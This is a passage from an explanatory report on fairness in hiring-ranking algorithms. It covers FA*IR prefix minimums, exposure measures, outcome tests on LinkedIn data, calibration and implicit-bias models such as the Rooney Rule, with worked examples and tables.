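| SAT test takers, top 1,500 | Women | 60% | 49% | 57% | 0.04% | 365 |
| Economists on XING, top 40 | Women | 30% | 28% | 28% | 0 | 0 |

Zehlike and colleagues describe the losses as small, and they are when measured by total quality, but individuals can still fall a long way down the list. On the SAT list, total quality fell by less than 0.05%, while one person dropped 365 places. Many test takers had nearly the same score, so that person had scored barely higher than the people who moved ahead. On a hiring list, such a drop could still decide who got an interview.

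The researchers also tried an older method that adjusts the protected group's scores to match the distribution of everyone else's. It usually reduced quality more and moved people further, but on the SAT list its largest drop in rank was smaller, at 241 places.

Only the last row comes from recruitment. When Zehlike and colleagues searched for economists on XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries, women made up 10% of the top ten and 27% of the top 40. Among market research analysts, men were scarcer at the top, making up 20% of the top ten and 43% of the top 40. XING does not disclose its ranking formula, so the researchers built their own score by adding months of work and months of education, then multiplying the sum by the number of profile views.

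With the profiles ranked by that score and targets set close to each group's existing share, FA\*IR changed nothing in any of the three searches tested. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much candidate quality an employer would lose by using the method. The measured losses are all real if the score is an accurate measure of quality, but if it underrates the protected group, reordering could improve the list.

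### How this differs from a ratio of 0.8 at every prefix

Applying the four-fifths rule at every prefix would be much stricter than FA\*IR near the top of the list. If half the applicants are women, an impact ratio of 0.8 requires women to hold at least 44% of the places. The first place would have to go to a woman, the top four would need two women, and the top seven would need four. FA\*IR's uncorrected minimums for these prefixes are zero, one and two. As explained earlier, no list can reach 0.8 for both men and women at every prefix. FA\*IR avoids this problem because it allows any gap that chance could easily produce.

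Further down a long list, FA\*IR becomes stricter than the four-fifths rule. Chance affects the share of women less in larger groups, so the minimum moves closer to the target. In the top 1,000 of a very large pool that is half women, FA\*IR requires about 480 women without the correction and about 463 with it, while a ratio of 0.8 requires only 445. Without the correction, FA\*IR becomes the stricter standard at around rank 130. A long list can therefore fail FA\*IR because of a gap too small to matter much, as it can fail the significance tests that courts use.

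The two standards also use different baselines. An impact ratio always measures each group's selections against its numbers in the applicant pool, while the user can set p to any share.

### Several groups at once

The original FA\*IR protects one group at a time. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues extended it to several groups in *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (2022). According to *A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (2025), most methods still handle one attribute at a time, such as race or gender, and neglect combinations of them.

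Separate minimums can leave out people who belong to two groups. Suppose the top four must include two women and two Black candidates. Two white women and two Black men would satisfy both rules, although no Black woman appears. An employer can add a minimum for Black women, but every further combination makes the groups smaller, and a test that allows for luck gives a small group little protection. At a target of 12%, for example, FA\*IR requires no member of the group until rank 19, even without the correction.

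The employer may also not know which groups someone will later examine. *Multi grouping robust fair ranking*, from Naver Labs, chooses a set of groupings in advance and tests which choices produce the fairest rankings when the assessment uses different groupings.

Another option is to change the scoring formula instead of reordering the list it produces. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) studies how to find scoring weights that give several groups fair shares of the top k while staying close to the original formula. The same formula then applies to every candidate, as it does with the vendors who give less weight to features closely correlated with race or sex. But weights that meet the target at one value of k may miss it at another.

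### Random orders that respect the limits

The methods described so far produce one fixed order. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2022), in *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings*, object that if several companies use the same recruitment system for similar jobs, they will all see the same people at the top. Someone ranked just below the point where recruiters stop reading would miss out at every company. Gorantla and colleagues also argue that scores contain errors and may reflect evaluators' implicit bias, so comparing a man's score with a woman's could be unreliable even when comparisons within each group are sound.

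They propose drawing a new order for each search.

1. List every way of dividing the top k places among the groups that respects the minimums and maximums, and pick one at random.
2. Decide at random which ranks go to which group.
3. Fill each group's ranks with its own members in score order.

Gorantla and colleagues proved that this is the only way to satisfy three conditions. First, the candidates within each group must stay in order of score. Second, every permitted division of places among the groups must be equally likely, and forbidden divisions must never occur. Third, once the division and the ranks above are settled, any two groups must be equally likely to appear in either order at the next two ranks.

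Suppose that between four and six of the top ten on the twenty-candidate list must be women. The software first picks the number of women, with each number equally likely, and then chooses their places at random. The highest-scoring woman comes first half of the time. About 3.3% of the orders begin with four men, because the limits apply only to the top ten as a whole. To prevent that, the employer can use a version of the method that also applies limits to shorter prefixes of the list.

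Every order drawn this way respects the limits, whereas other randomized methods guarantee fair treatment only on average over many draws. This matters if the limits are a legal requirement. But the software never compares scores across groups, so the highest-scoring woman is ranked first in half of the draws whether she is one point behind the best man or thirty. If the scores are accurate for both groups, the employer is ignoring useful information. Candidates may also find it hard to accept that their place depended partly on a random number, although the same people would not lose out every time.

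### Missing and incorrect group labels

All of these methods require data on each candidate's group. As the vendors' audits showed, that information is often missing, and a platform that guesses it from names will make mistakes. Mehrotra and Vishnoi note in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* that such errors can significantly undermine the guarantees of existing methods.

Mislabeling can do a lot of damage when the protected group is small. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are women and that software mislabels 10% of each sex. It will label 90 women and 90 men as women. A rule requiring two women in the top ten would then draw on a group that is only half female. If men also tend to have higher scores, the highest-ranked people in that group will mostly be men, and the reordering will help them instead of women.

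Mehrotra and Vishnoi developed a method that accounts for errors in candidates' group labels, assuming that the errors are random and independent between candidates. Guesses based on names may not meet that assumption. For instance, a program trained mostly on European names might be wrong far more often about applicants from elsewhere.

Measuring a gap in representation can be done with less accurate group labels than correcting it. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) estimates rND and rKL for search results when the group labels are unknown. An auditor may estimate women's share of the top 50 reasonably well even if many guesses about individuals' gender are wrong, as long as the mistakes roughly cancel out or the auditor knows how often they occur. But reordering the list requires deciding which people to move, so each mistake affects someone's chances.

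### Choosing the target share

The target share affects the result more than any other setting. With uncorrected minimums, the twenty-candidate list passes if the target for women is 0.4, fails at rank four if it is 0.5, and fails at ranks three, four, five and seven if it is 0.6. There is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these targets. Zehlike and colleagues expect the target to come from a law or a voluntary commitment. They mention a US goal that 12% of workers in federal agencies should be people with disabilities and a Spanish rule that women must make up at least 40% of candidates in certain elections.

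In hiring, the obvious choices for the target are the group's share of applicants and its share of some wider population, such as qualified workers in the region. Suppose women are 20% of the applicants for an engineering job and half of the population. FA\*IR accepts a top ten with no women if the target is 0.2, but requires at least three if the target is 0.5.

Basing the target on the applicant pool keeps the test focused on the ranking software, which did not decide who applied. But it leaves out earlier losses, such as women put off by job advertisements or missed by a search engine. A target based on the population includes those losses, but it makes the software responsible for them, and the pool may not have enough people to meet it. If 30 of 100 applicants are women and the employer requires half at every depth, the women run out by rank 60 and the last 40 places all go to men.

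Cartier van Dissel and colleagues suggest a softer version that starts at the target and drifts toward the group's share of the pool. If t is the target and s is the share of the pool, each woman gets the following weight in a random draw, while each man has a weight of 1:

weight = [t ÷ (1 − t)] × [(1 − s) ÷ s]

For a target of 50% and a pool that is 30% women, the weight is 2.33. The first place then has an even chance of going to a woman, and the expected share of women falls gradually down the list. This spreads the remaining women further down the list but gives them less help in the later places than a fixed target would.

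Whether a minimum is a test or a quota depends on how the employer uses it. An employer using the table as a test checks the features and training data when lists keep failing, and changes the order only if it finds a fault. This is much as enforcement agencies intended the four-fifths rule to work. A failure is only a reason to investigate, because FA\*IR compares the order with random draws and does not consider qualifications. Zehlike and colleagues say that the algorithm cannot determine whether a low ranking was justified, and they leave that judgment to the user.

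Once the software reorders the list to meet the table, the minimum operates as a quota. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways for a university to admit more students from a disadvantaged group: changing the weights in a formula that applies to everyone, adding bonus points for members of the group, or reserving a share of the places. The paper finds that simple policies could raise the group's admissions without much loss of quality, and it treats a quota as a separate pass mark for each group. FA\*IR does much the same when a minimum forces a change. If the employer with the twenty-candidate list interviews four people, the fourth man loses his interview to a woman with a lower score, and he would have kept it if he had been a woman.

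## Measuring the attention each group receives

The methods in the previous section count the places each group receives. Some researchers measure attention instead, because a high place helps a candidate only if employers look there. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) describe exposure as the scarce resource that a ranking distributes, and argue that it largely determines an applicant's chance of an interview.

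Singh and Joachims give the example of a website that shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job. Each applicant's score is the share of employers who would find that person suitable: 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 for three men, and 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 for three women. Sorting by score puts all the men first. If attention falls with rank as is often assumed for search engines, the women get 45% less attention than the men on average, although their scores average only 0.03 lower. (Singh and Joachims put the difference at 30%, apparently because they subtracted one average from the other.) A pass/fail test with a pass mark of 0.7 would miss this difference, because all six applicants would pass and the women's impact ratio would be 1.0.

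### Two attention curves and one list

Exposure is the attention a candidate can expect to receive because of his or her rank. To calculate it, researchers choose a weight v(r) that gets smaller as the rank r gets larger, and then take the average for each group:

exposure of a group = sum of v(r) over the ranks its members hold ÷ number of members

exposure ratio = women's exposure ÷ men's exposure

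The usual weight for the candidate at rank r is 1/log₂(r + 1), which gives 1 to the first candidate, 0.63 to the second, 0.43 to the fourth and 0.29 to the tenth. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* adopts it because it falls smoothly and has convenient mathematical properties, but these reasons are not evidence of how recruiters read. *Measuring Group Advantage* (Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner, 2021) uses the steeper weight 1/r, which gives the tenth candidate 0.10.

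With the logarithmic weight, the men on the twenty-candidate list have an average exposure of 0.416 and the women 0.288, a ratio of 0.69. With a weight of 1/r, the averages are 0.257 and 0.103, a ratio of 0.40. The impact ratio at the top ten is 1.0.

An impact ratio is an exposure ratio with an attention curve that assigns equal attention to everyone above the cut-off and none to everyone below it. Other curves give different results for the same list.

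| Assumed attention | Share going to the top four | Women's exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for the top ten, none below | 40% | 1.00 |
| Falls steadily, to half by rank 20 | 26% | 0.91 |
| 1/log₂(r + 1) | 36% | 0.69 |
| 1/r | 58% | 0.40 |
| Falls by a quarter at each rank | 69% | 0.31 |
| Halves at each rank, none below rank five | 97% | 0.03 |

The list would pass a four-fifths threshold on the first two curves and fail on the rest. The result can also differ between the two standard weights. A list that alternates men and women, starting with a man, has a ratio of 0.86 with the logarithmic weight and 0.69 with 1/r, so whoever picks the curve can decide whether the list passes.

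A little evidence suggests that the logarithmic curve is more realistic. It gives the bottom half of a twenty-person list 35% of the attention, while 1/r gives it 19%. In the shortlisting experiment by Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 31% of choices came from the bottom half when candidates were evenly matched, which is closer to the logarithmic figure. But the participants weren't recruiters, and the 31% measures which candidates they chose rather than which they looked at.

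*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) notes that items that stand out visually can draw more attention than their position would suggest. A green "highly recommend" label, like the ones some Pymetrics clients saw, might have that effect.

The ratio is also sensitive to chance. On the twenty-candidate list, the women's exposure is about 1.55 standard deviations below the average for random orders with either standard weight. That is below the usual threshold of 2.0, and because the deviation is about the same for both weights, the ratio of 0.40 is no stronger evidence of bias than the ratio of 0.69. Randomly shuffling the twenty candidates would give one sex or the other a ratio below 0.8 in roughly 40% of orders with the logarithmic weight, and in roughly 80% with 1/r. Applying the four-fifths threshold to exposure would therefore flag many lists whose imbalance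 was due to chance.

Much of this comes from the first rank. When exposure is weighted by 1/r, the man at the top accounts for 39% of all the men's exposure. If he traded places with the woman at rank five, the women's ratio would rise from 0.40 to 1.03, although men would still hold ranks two to five.

### Finding the best mixture of orders

Singh and Joachims also proposed a method for sharing exposure, which finds the mixture of orders that is most useful to employers while satisfying a chosen fairness rule. Twenty people can be ranked in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, so the method uses a matrix of 400 probabilities instead of comparing the orders one by one. In this matrix, P(i, j) is the chance that candidate i appears at rank j.

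1. Give each candidate a merit score u(i), such as the chance that an employer will find that person suitable.
2. Require the probabilities for each candidate to add up to 1, and those for each rank to add up to 1, so that every person gets one place and every place one person.
3. Add the fairness rule. A candidate's exposure is now an average over possible ranks, Σ P(i, j) × v(j), summed over j.
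4. Find the probabilities that give the highest expected value, Σ P(i, j) × u(i) × v(j), summed over all candidates and ranks.
5. Break the matrix down into actual orders, each with its own probability, and draw one of them for each employer.

Every quantity here is a sum of probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The last step always works, and for twenty candidates it needs at most 362 orders. In the example with six applicants, two orders were enough to give men and women equal exposure, and the expected value fell by only 0.4%.

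### Equal exposure or exposure in proportion to merit

The user still has to choose the fairness rule. Equal exposure is the simplest, but it does not depend on merit. Singh and Joachims point out that if the three women had scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and the men had scores of about 0.8, the rule would still produce the same mixture of orders. The expected value would then fall by about a fifth, because employers would keep finding unsuitable people near the top.

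The alternative is to make each group's exposure proportional to its average merit:

men's exposure ÷ men's average merit = women's exposure ÷ women's average merit

In the original example, the women's average score is 96% of the men's, so they would get 96% as much exposure. This seems a better answer to the complaint that a tiny difference in score produces a large difference in attention, but it has its own problems.

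Giving attention in proportion to merit makes sense only if a score of zero means no merit at all. Otherwise, adding the same number of points to everyone's score changes the result, which was also a flaw in New York City's first draft formula. A probability of being suitable has a natural zero, but a vendor's match score may not.

Sometimes no order can satisfy the rule. On a list of ten men and ten women, ranking all the men first gives them 1.82 times the women's exposure with the logarithmic weight, the most that any order can give them. If the men's average merit were twice the women's, the rule would require twice the exposure.

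Singh and Joachims call the proportional rule a "disparate treatment" constraint and a related rule about clicks a "disparate impact" constraint. Neither term has its legal meaning here. Raj and Ekstrand (2020) renamed the corresponding measures in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* to avoid the confusion.

### Taking turns at the top

Even when two groups get equal exposure, individuals within them may not. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, start from the individual. They want each person's attention to be proportional to that person's relevance, their word for how well someone suits the search. A single ranking can't achieve this, since two equally suitable people can't both be first. They therefore keep a running total for each person over many rankings:

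unfairness = Σ |A(i) − R(i)|

A(i) is the attention that person i has received so far, and R(i) is the person's relevance added up over the same rankings. Both are scaled so that each ranking adds one unit of attention and one unit of relevance, divided among the candidates. Before each new search, the software moves up people who have received less attention than their relevance warrants. Suppose that two candidates have relevance of 0.6 and 0.4, and that employers look only at the top candidate on the list. The candidate with relevance of 0.6 should then be ranked first in three of every five searches.

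The employer can limit how much quality each list loses through reordering. This limit matters a good deal when candidates differ widely. In one simulation, where relevance fell exponentially with rank and only the top person got attention, requiring each list to keep at least half of its original quality ruled out any useful change.

Balancing can also take a long time. If everyone is equally suitable and only the top place gets attention, giving everyone a turn takes as many searches as there are people. Biega and colleagues found much the same with real Airbnb listings when they put little or no limit on the loss of quality. In Geneva, which had 1,728 listings, unfairness came close to zero about once every 1,728 searches. Balancing took longer still on data from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, because each person appeared in relatively few rankings.

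*What's in a Query* (2025) also balances attention across a series of different searches, reordering each list without knowing which searches will follow. It uses the logarithmic curve as an example of how attention might fall.

### One job and one list

A job opening usually produces one list and one hire, so it is fair to ask what averaging achieves. The twenty-candidate list gives a simple test. Make a second list by swapping the best man with the best woman, the second-best man with the second-best woman, and so on:

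W W W W M M W M M M W M W M W M W M W M

If the software picks one of the two lists at random, with equal probability, men and women have the same expected exposure, whatever the attention curve. But each recruiter still sees either four men or four women at the top, which is the gap that prefix constraints are meant to catch.

Over many openings, the coin evens out the groups' chances. In the earlier example of an interviewer who works down the top ten, the coin lowers the chance that a man gets the job from 73% to 47% and raises the chance that a woman does from 22% to 47%.

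It does less for an individual applicant. A woman who applied once and lost the toss has no later list on which to make up the difference, and the benefit goes to another woman applying for a different job. The Supreme Court rejected a similar exchange in *Connecticut v. Teal*, holding that promoting other Black employees was no defense to claims by those who had failed the test.

Balancing makes more sense where the same people appear in many searches. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, divide hiring into four stages, starting with sourcing, when employers build a pool of candidates, and screening, when they narrow it down. A profile on a networking site can turn up in hundreds of sourcing searches, so a low place in one can be offset in another. That can't happen when one employer screens an application once. According to the survey,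 employers may use the same scoring software at either stage, so a vendor can't assume that averaging will work for every client.

Randomizing a single list may still make sense when the scores are too imprecise to separate the candidates. Raj and Ekstrand describe a measure, developed by Fernando Diaz and colleagues, whose ideal is a ranking in which equally relevant people are equally likely to appear in any order. Suppose the top eight people on the twenty-candidate list, five men and three women, are effectively tied. Shuffling those eight raises the women's expected exposure ratio from 0.69 to 0.89 with the logarithmic weight, and from 0.40 to 0.76 with 1/r.

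The software can shuffle the eight candidates without knowing anyone's sex, and each has the same chance of coming first. This amounts to drawing lots among people the employer can't tell apart. But if the scores do contain useful information about those eight, the employer loses it.

Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same order. This is sensible for usability and would also stop a recruiter from refreshing the page until a preferred candidate came up. But attention is then averaged only across employers, because each employer sees only one order for a given search.

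### How often the measures disagree

The choice among measures would matter less if they usually agreed. Kuhlman and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, several measures reach their best value together, including exposure, a pairwise measure and the prefix measures rND and rKL from the previous section. They also proved that improving one of these measures improves the others, though this second proof does not cover the pairwise measure.

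The main condition is that a group's chance of holding a place always rises or always falls from the top of the list to the bottom. In a test using about 90 experts' weekly rankings of American football quarterbacks, with the players grouped by conference, the rankings were consistent with this condition in ten of fifteen weeks.

In the twenty-candidate list, women are absent from the top four places, hold five of the next six and then alternate with men. rND gives this list a perfect score when it is calculated every ten ranks, but both exposure ratios are well below 0.8. A vendor whose lists regularly looked like this would get contradictory results.

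Even when the conditions hold, the measures can give very different scores to the same gap. Kuhlman and colleagues simulated rankings in which a minority group, making up 20% of the list, filled all the bottom places. On a scale where 1 is the most unfair, most measures gave a score of around 0.5. The pairwise measure, which counts how often a member of one group ranks above a member of the other, gave 1. Kuhlman and colleagues recommend the pairwise measure for auditing, especially when the protected group is small.

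If each man on the twenty-candidate list is paired with each woman, the woman ranks higher in 37 of the 100 pairs. This count gives the same information as the gap in average rank that the court used in the firefighter case. It also has the same weakness, because a swap at the bottom of the list counts as much as one at the top.

Raj and Ekstrand found less agreement between measures in real systems. They compared measures on four book recommenders and on 42 entries from three academic search tasks, checking whether the measures put the systems in the same order from most to least fair. The measures showed no clear consensus, and those that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. The most consistent pair of measures was positively correlated in all four experiments. None of the data came from hiring, but recruiters' searches would raise many of the same problems.

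They could not tell which design choices caused the disagreements. There are several candidates.

- **The target.** Some measures aim for equal exposure, others for a group's share of the population or its share of merit.
- **Missing data.** The prefix measures were so fragile when group labels were missing that Raj and Ekstrand left them out of the comparison. A list with fewer than ten people of known group would count as perfectly fair.
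- **The attention curve.** In later work, Raj (2022), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results*, reports that almost all the measures were sensitive to their parameter settings, and that two were highly sensitive to the choice of weighting. Even the logarithmic weight comes in two versions. The one in Raj and Ekstrand's comparison gives ranks one and two the same weight, which lowers the women's ratio on the twenty-candidate list from 0.69 to 0.63.

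The length of the list matters too. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* tested eleven measures against thirteen properties that a good measure might have, and most satisfied only a few. The exposure ratio, for example, has no fixed worst value. If the groups are equal in size and every woman ranks below every man, the logarithmic ratio is 0.55 on a list of twenty, 0.62 on a list of 100 and just over 0.80 on a list of 5,000. A completely segregated ranking of 5,000 people would therefore pass a four-fifths test. With 1/r, the worst value falls as the list grows, from 0.23 on a list of twenty to 0.08 on a list of 5,000.

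For a single ranking, Raj and Ekstrand recommend comparing each group's share of total exposure with a target share. Women make up half of the twenty-candidate list and get 41% of the exposure with the logarithmic weight, or 29% with 1/r. This measure works with more than two groups and with uncertain group labels. Users can choose the weighting curve and the target, which is useful, but two auditors who choose differently will get results that can't be compared.

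Recent audits of recruitment software do not always measure exposure. In their ManpowerGroup test, published in August 2026, Yashwant and colleagues cite Singh and Joachims for the view that exposure is the right thing to examine, but none of their nine measures calculates it. Changes in score and in who stayed in the top ten were within the set limits, but a measure of movement in rank and a measure of ranking quality each gave borderline results. One of those results was for the neutral résumés, to which the researchers had added no personal details.

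## Testing whether the order is accurate for each group

Apart from exposure in proportion to merit, the measures in the last two sections give the twenty-candidate list the same result whether or not the four men at the top are the best people for the job. On a rival view, a test should mainly establish whether they are, because a ranking is fair if it orders people by how well they would do the job, even if one group gets few of the top places.

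Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, give this view a precise form. They call a ranking unbiased if it maximizes the expected value of:

Σ w(r) × Y(r)

Y(r) is the outcome for the person at rank r, such as whether a recruiter contacts them, and w(r) is a weight that shrinks further down the list. Sorting people by expected outcome, using everything known about them, maximizes the expected sum of w(r)Y(r) over the list. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker analyzed discrimination as a taste. When this idea is applied to rankings, a biased ranker treats each member of a group as worth a fixed amount less than the evidence suggests.

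### Calibration, differential validity and pairwise accuracy

A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all get a score of 0.6, which is meant to be their chance of doing well in a job. If 60 of the men and 75 of the women do well, the score underrates the women, who belong higher on the list.

Calibration isn't enough by itself, because calibrated scores can still rank applicants by sex alone. If 60% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants would do well, a vendor could score every man 0.6 and every woman 0.5. Each score would match the share of people with that score who would do well, but every man would rank above every woman.

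An auditor therefore also needs to know how well the score separates strong candidates from weak ones. Pairwise accuracy measures how often a person who does well has a higher score than a person who doesn't, counting a tie as half. In the example above, pairwise accuracy among the women would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A score has differential validity if it predicts outcomes better for one group than for another.

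The following scores are calibrated but have differential validity.

| Group | Score | Candidates | Candidates who would do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Women | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Women | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Men | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

Pairwise accuracy is 80% among the men and 60% among the women. Half of each group would do well, yet the top five are all men, because the software has strong evidence about the men and only weak evidence about the women. Moving women into the top five would replace people who have an 80% chance of doing well with people who have a 60% chance. Better information about the women would help more. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that a model can perform much worse for groups with less training data.

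An employer that selected the top ten would turn away two of the five women who would do well, but only one of the five men who would. The impact ratio would still be 1.0, so the employer might think nothing was wrong.

Auditors can also calculate pairwise accuracy between groups. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) separates comparisons within groups from comparisons between them, and shows that overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two. A woman who would do well outranks a man who wouldn't in 80% of pairs, and a man who would do well outranks a woman who wouldn't in 80% of pairs too. Overall accuracy, however, is 70% for women and 80% for men. An auditor who checked only the comparisons between groups would miss this difference.

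The pairwise measure described earlier, which does not use outcomes, would also miss it because women are ahead in 50 of the 100 pairs. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019) suggests that such a measure may still be useful when the people rating candidates lack the expertise to compare the groups.

### The outcome test on LinkedIn data

An outside auditor often can't see the scores, but the test that Roth and colleagues propose needs only the order of candidates, their groups and their outcomes.

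1. Collect many ranked lists.
2. Find the places where a woman is directly above a man, and compare their average outcomes at each rank.
3. Do the same where a man is directly above a woman.
4. If the lower-ranked people do better on average, swapping them with the people above would have improved the lists, so the ranking was not unbiased.

On the twenty-candidate list, the man at rank four is directly above a woman. One pair is not enough to judge whether the order is accurate, but if, across 1,000 similar lists, recruiters contacted 30% of the men at rank four and 36% of the women directly below them, the software would be ranking those women too low.

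Rank itself can affect who gets contacted, so an auditor may have to correct for it. Suppose 33% of the men were contacted, and 32% of the women, who were ranked one place lower. Suppose also that an experiment with shuffled lists had shown that moving up one place raises contacts by a tenth. In the men's place, about 35% of the women would have been contacted, so the women should have ranked above the men.

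Roth and colleagues tried the test on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that notified members about jobs. The algorithm predicted whether each member would apply and whether a recruiter would then pay attention to the application. It combined the two predictions into a score and notified everyone above a threshold. For each of about 193,000 jobs, the researchers, one of whom worked at LinkedIn, sorted up to 11 notified members by score. Since nobody had seen these lists, rank could not have influenced the outcomes.

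Where a woman was directly above a man, the man had the better average outcome at all ten ranks tested. The difference was statistically significant at eight of them, and a joint test put the probability of such a pattern under an unbiased ranking at 0.0004. Where a man was directly above a woman, the man again did better, as the higher-ranked candidate should. The researchers then checked the scores directly and found that men had better outcomes than women with the same score, so the algorithm was underrating men relative to women. LinkedIn has since retired that version.

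Moving women further up these lists would have made the order less accurate by the algorithm's own standard. This would hold even if women held too few of the top places to meet a representation constraint, because the outcome test does not depend on how many women are on the list. The finding is therefore a problem for any policy based on the assumption that software always underrates women, including the re-ranking that LinkedIn uses in its recruiter search.

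The study can't show whether the men were better qualified, because the outcome depended partly on who chose to apply and which applications recruiters noticed. Men may have been more willing to apply, or recruiters may have favored them.

A biased ranking can also pass the outcome test. Suppose software takes two percentage points off every woman's estimated chance of success, and candidates next to each other on the list are typically five points apart. Men would still have a success rate about three points higher than the women just below them. Small biases are easier to detect on long lists, where the gaps between candidates are smaller. If estimated chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the typical gap is about nine points for ten candidates and one point for 100.

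An auditor who has the scores can avoid much of this problem by comparing only people whose scores are close. *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (2023) does this within each search, using pairs in which the member of the group being tested scored slightly lower. If those people do better on average than the people they are paired with, the software should rank them higher.

### When the outcomes are biased

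All these tests treat the recorded outcome as the truth. In hiring, that outcome may be a supervisor's rating or an earlier hiring decision. The survey by Fabris and colleagues describes how stereotypes about competence can lower the ratings of women and Black employees. Ratings can also depend on personal relationships with managers, which puts minority employees at a disadvantage if few managers belong to their group.

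Suppose 70% of men and 70% of women do their jobs well, but supervisors give good ratings to 70% of the men and only 55% of the women. A model that predicts the ratings perfectly will be calibrated and will pass the outcome test, but it will rank women lower than their work deserves. Comparing selection rates doesn't require the ratings, so, as Raghavan and Kim point out, it can reveal a gap that validity tests treat as justified.

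It might help to use a different outcome, such as sales figures or length of employment, which may be less open to a supervisor's prejudice, although a woman given a worse sales territory will sell less. An auditor has to examine how the employer produced the data, because no formula can do that.

### Reserving a place under implicit bias

Reserving places for a group usually lowers the average score of the people selected, but it may raise their actual quality if the scores undervalue that group. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when this happens. Implicit bias is an unconscious tendency to judge members of a group less favorably.

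The National Football League adopted the Rooney Rule in 2002, requiring teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coaching job. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) reports that the league later raised the number to two. Supporters say the rule offsets bias. Critics answer that the finalists may all come from the majority because they are the strongest candidates, especially if few minority candidates are available.

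In the model, there are n majority applicants and αn minority applicants. Everyone has a true potential, and both groups' potentials come from the same distribution:

share of people with potential of at least t = t^−(1+δ), for t of 1 or more

In this model, candidates' potential follows a power law, so a few people are far better than the rest. The committee judges majority candidates correctly but divides each minority candidate's potential by a bias factor β. It then chooses the k candidates with the highest estimated potential. Under the Rooney Rule, if all k are from the majority, the best minority candidate replaces the lowest-ranked of them.

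The simplest case is a committee that ranks every majority candidate above every minority candidate. Suppose it chooses two finalists, δ is 1, and the best majority candidate has an expected potential of 100. Under the model, the second-best majority candidate has an expected potential of 50, so the total without the rule is 150. The best minority candidate's expected potential is 100 × √α.

- With equal numbers of applicants, it is 100, and the rule raises the total to 200.
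- With 30 minority applicants for every 100 majority applicants, it is 55, and the total rises to 155.
- With 20 for every 100, it is 45, and the total falls to 145.

For other values of δ, the rule helps in this case if:

α > [δ ÷ (1 + δ)]^(1 + δ)

A minority group can be quite small and still meet this condition, because the best person in a small group may be well ahead of the second-best person in a large one.

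Most committees are less biased than this, and a less biased committee is more likely to be right when it passes over a minority candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan's exact formula gives the following thresholds for two finalists, a δ of 1 and a large applicant pool.

| Minority applicants per 100 majority applicants | The rule raises expected quality if the committee sees less than this share of minority candidates' potential |
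|---|---|
| 100 | 54% |
| 50 | 35% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 25 or fewer | Never |

These conditions are hard to meet. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) cites research on managerial jobs in which women had to show roughly twice as much evidence of competence as men to seem equally competent. If that means a committee rates women's potential at half its true value, the rule helps slightly when equal numbers of men and women apply, and hurts when half as many women as men apply.

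Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if the rule helps with k finalists, it also helps with k + 1, so the conditions are easier to meet with more finalists. They also considered jobs in which potential has an upper limit. With two finalists and equal numbers of applicants from each group, the rule then helps whenever the pool is large enough and the bias keeps even the best minority candidates' apparent potential clearly below that limit.

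The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that both groups have the same distribution of potential. Kleinberg and Raghavan defend this as the natural case to study first, and say that real differences often appear small compared with the effects of bias. If one group had fewer strong candidates, the thresholds would be harder to reach.

### Minimums for a whole ranking

Celis and colleagues extend the model from choosing a few finalists to ranking all the candidates, with a minimum number from the undervalued group in the top k places for every k. Suppose three men have true values of 10, 8 and 6, three women have 9, 7 and 5, and an evaluator halves the women's values. The evaluator ranks all the men first. A rule requiring at least one woman in the top two and two in the top four restores the correct order, with men and women alternating.

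This works because the evaluator still ranks the women correctly among themselves and is wrong only about how the two groups compare. Celis and colleagues proved that under this kind of bias, some set of minimums recovers the best ranking, however large the bias. But finding those minimums generally requires knowing people's true values, in which case the employer could sort by those values instead.

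There is a simpler rule if both groups' true values come from the same distribution. In the correct ranking, the expected number of women in the top k is then:

k × (women on the list ÷ everyone on the list)

Celis and colleagues set the minimum for each prefix at the group's share of the pool. They proved that when candidates' values are spread evenly between two limits, this recovers nearly all the quality lost to bias on long lists, under mild conditions on how attention falls with rank. The employer doesn't need to know the size of the bias, which is a considerable advantage over asking evaluators to correct their own scores, since they may not know how biased they are.

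A strictly proportional minimum can do harm on a short list. Even when scores are accurate and the groups are equally able, chance will sometimes put men in the top four places. Unlike FA\*IR, the minimum makes no allowance for chance, so it would override the correct order.

Celis and colleagues tested whether requiring a minimum number of women could correct a biased ranking. They used scores from India's 2009 engineering entrance exam, which 98,028 women and 286,942 men took. They treated the scores as true ability, simulated an evaluator who reduced women's scores to a half or a quarter of their true value, and ranked the top 100 of 1,000 candidates. Minimums up to women's share of the pool raised the true quality of the ranking. When the evaluator was unbiased, minimums reduced quality only slightly unless they were very high. The researchers built the bias into the simulation, so the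 results show how well minimums work if such bias exists but are not evidence that it does.

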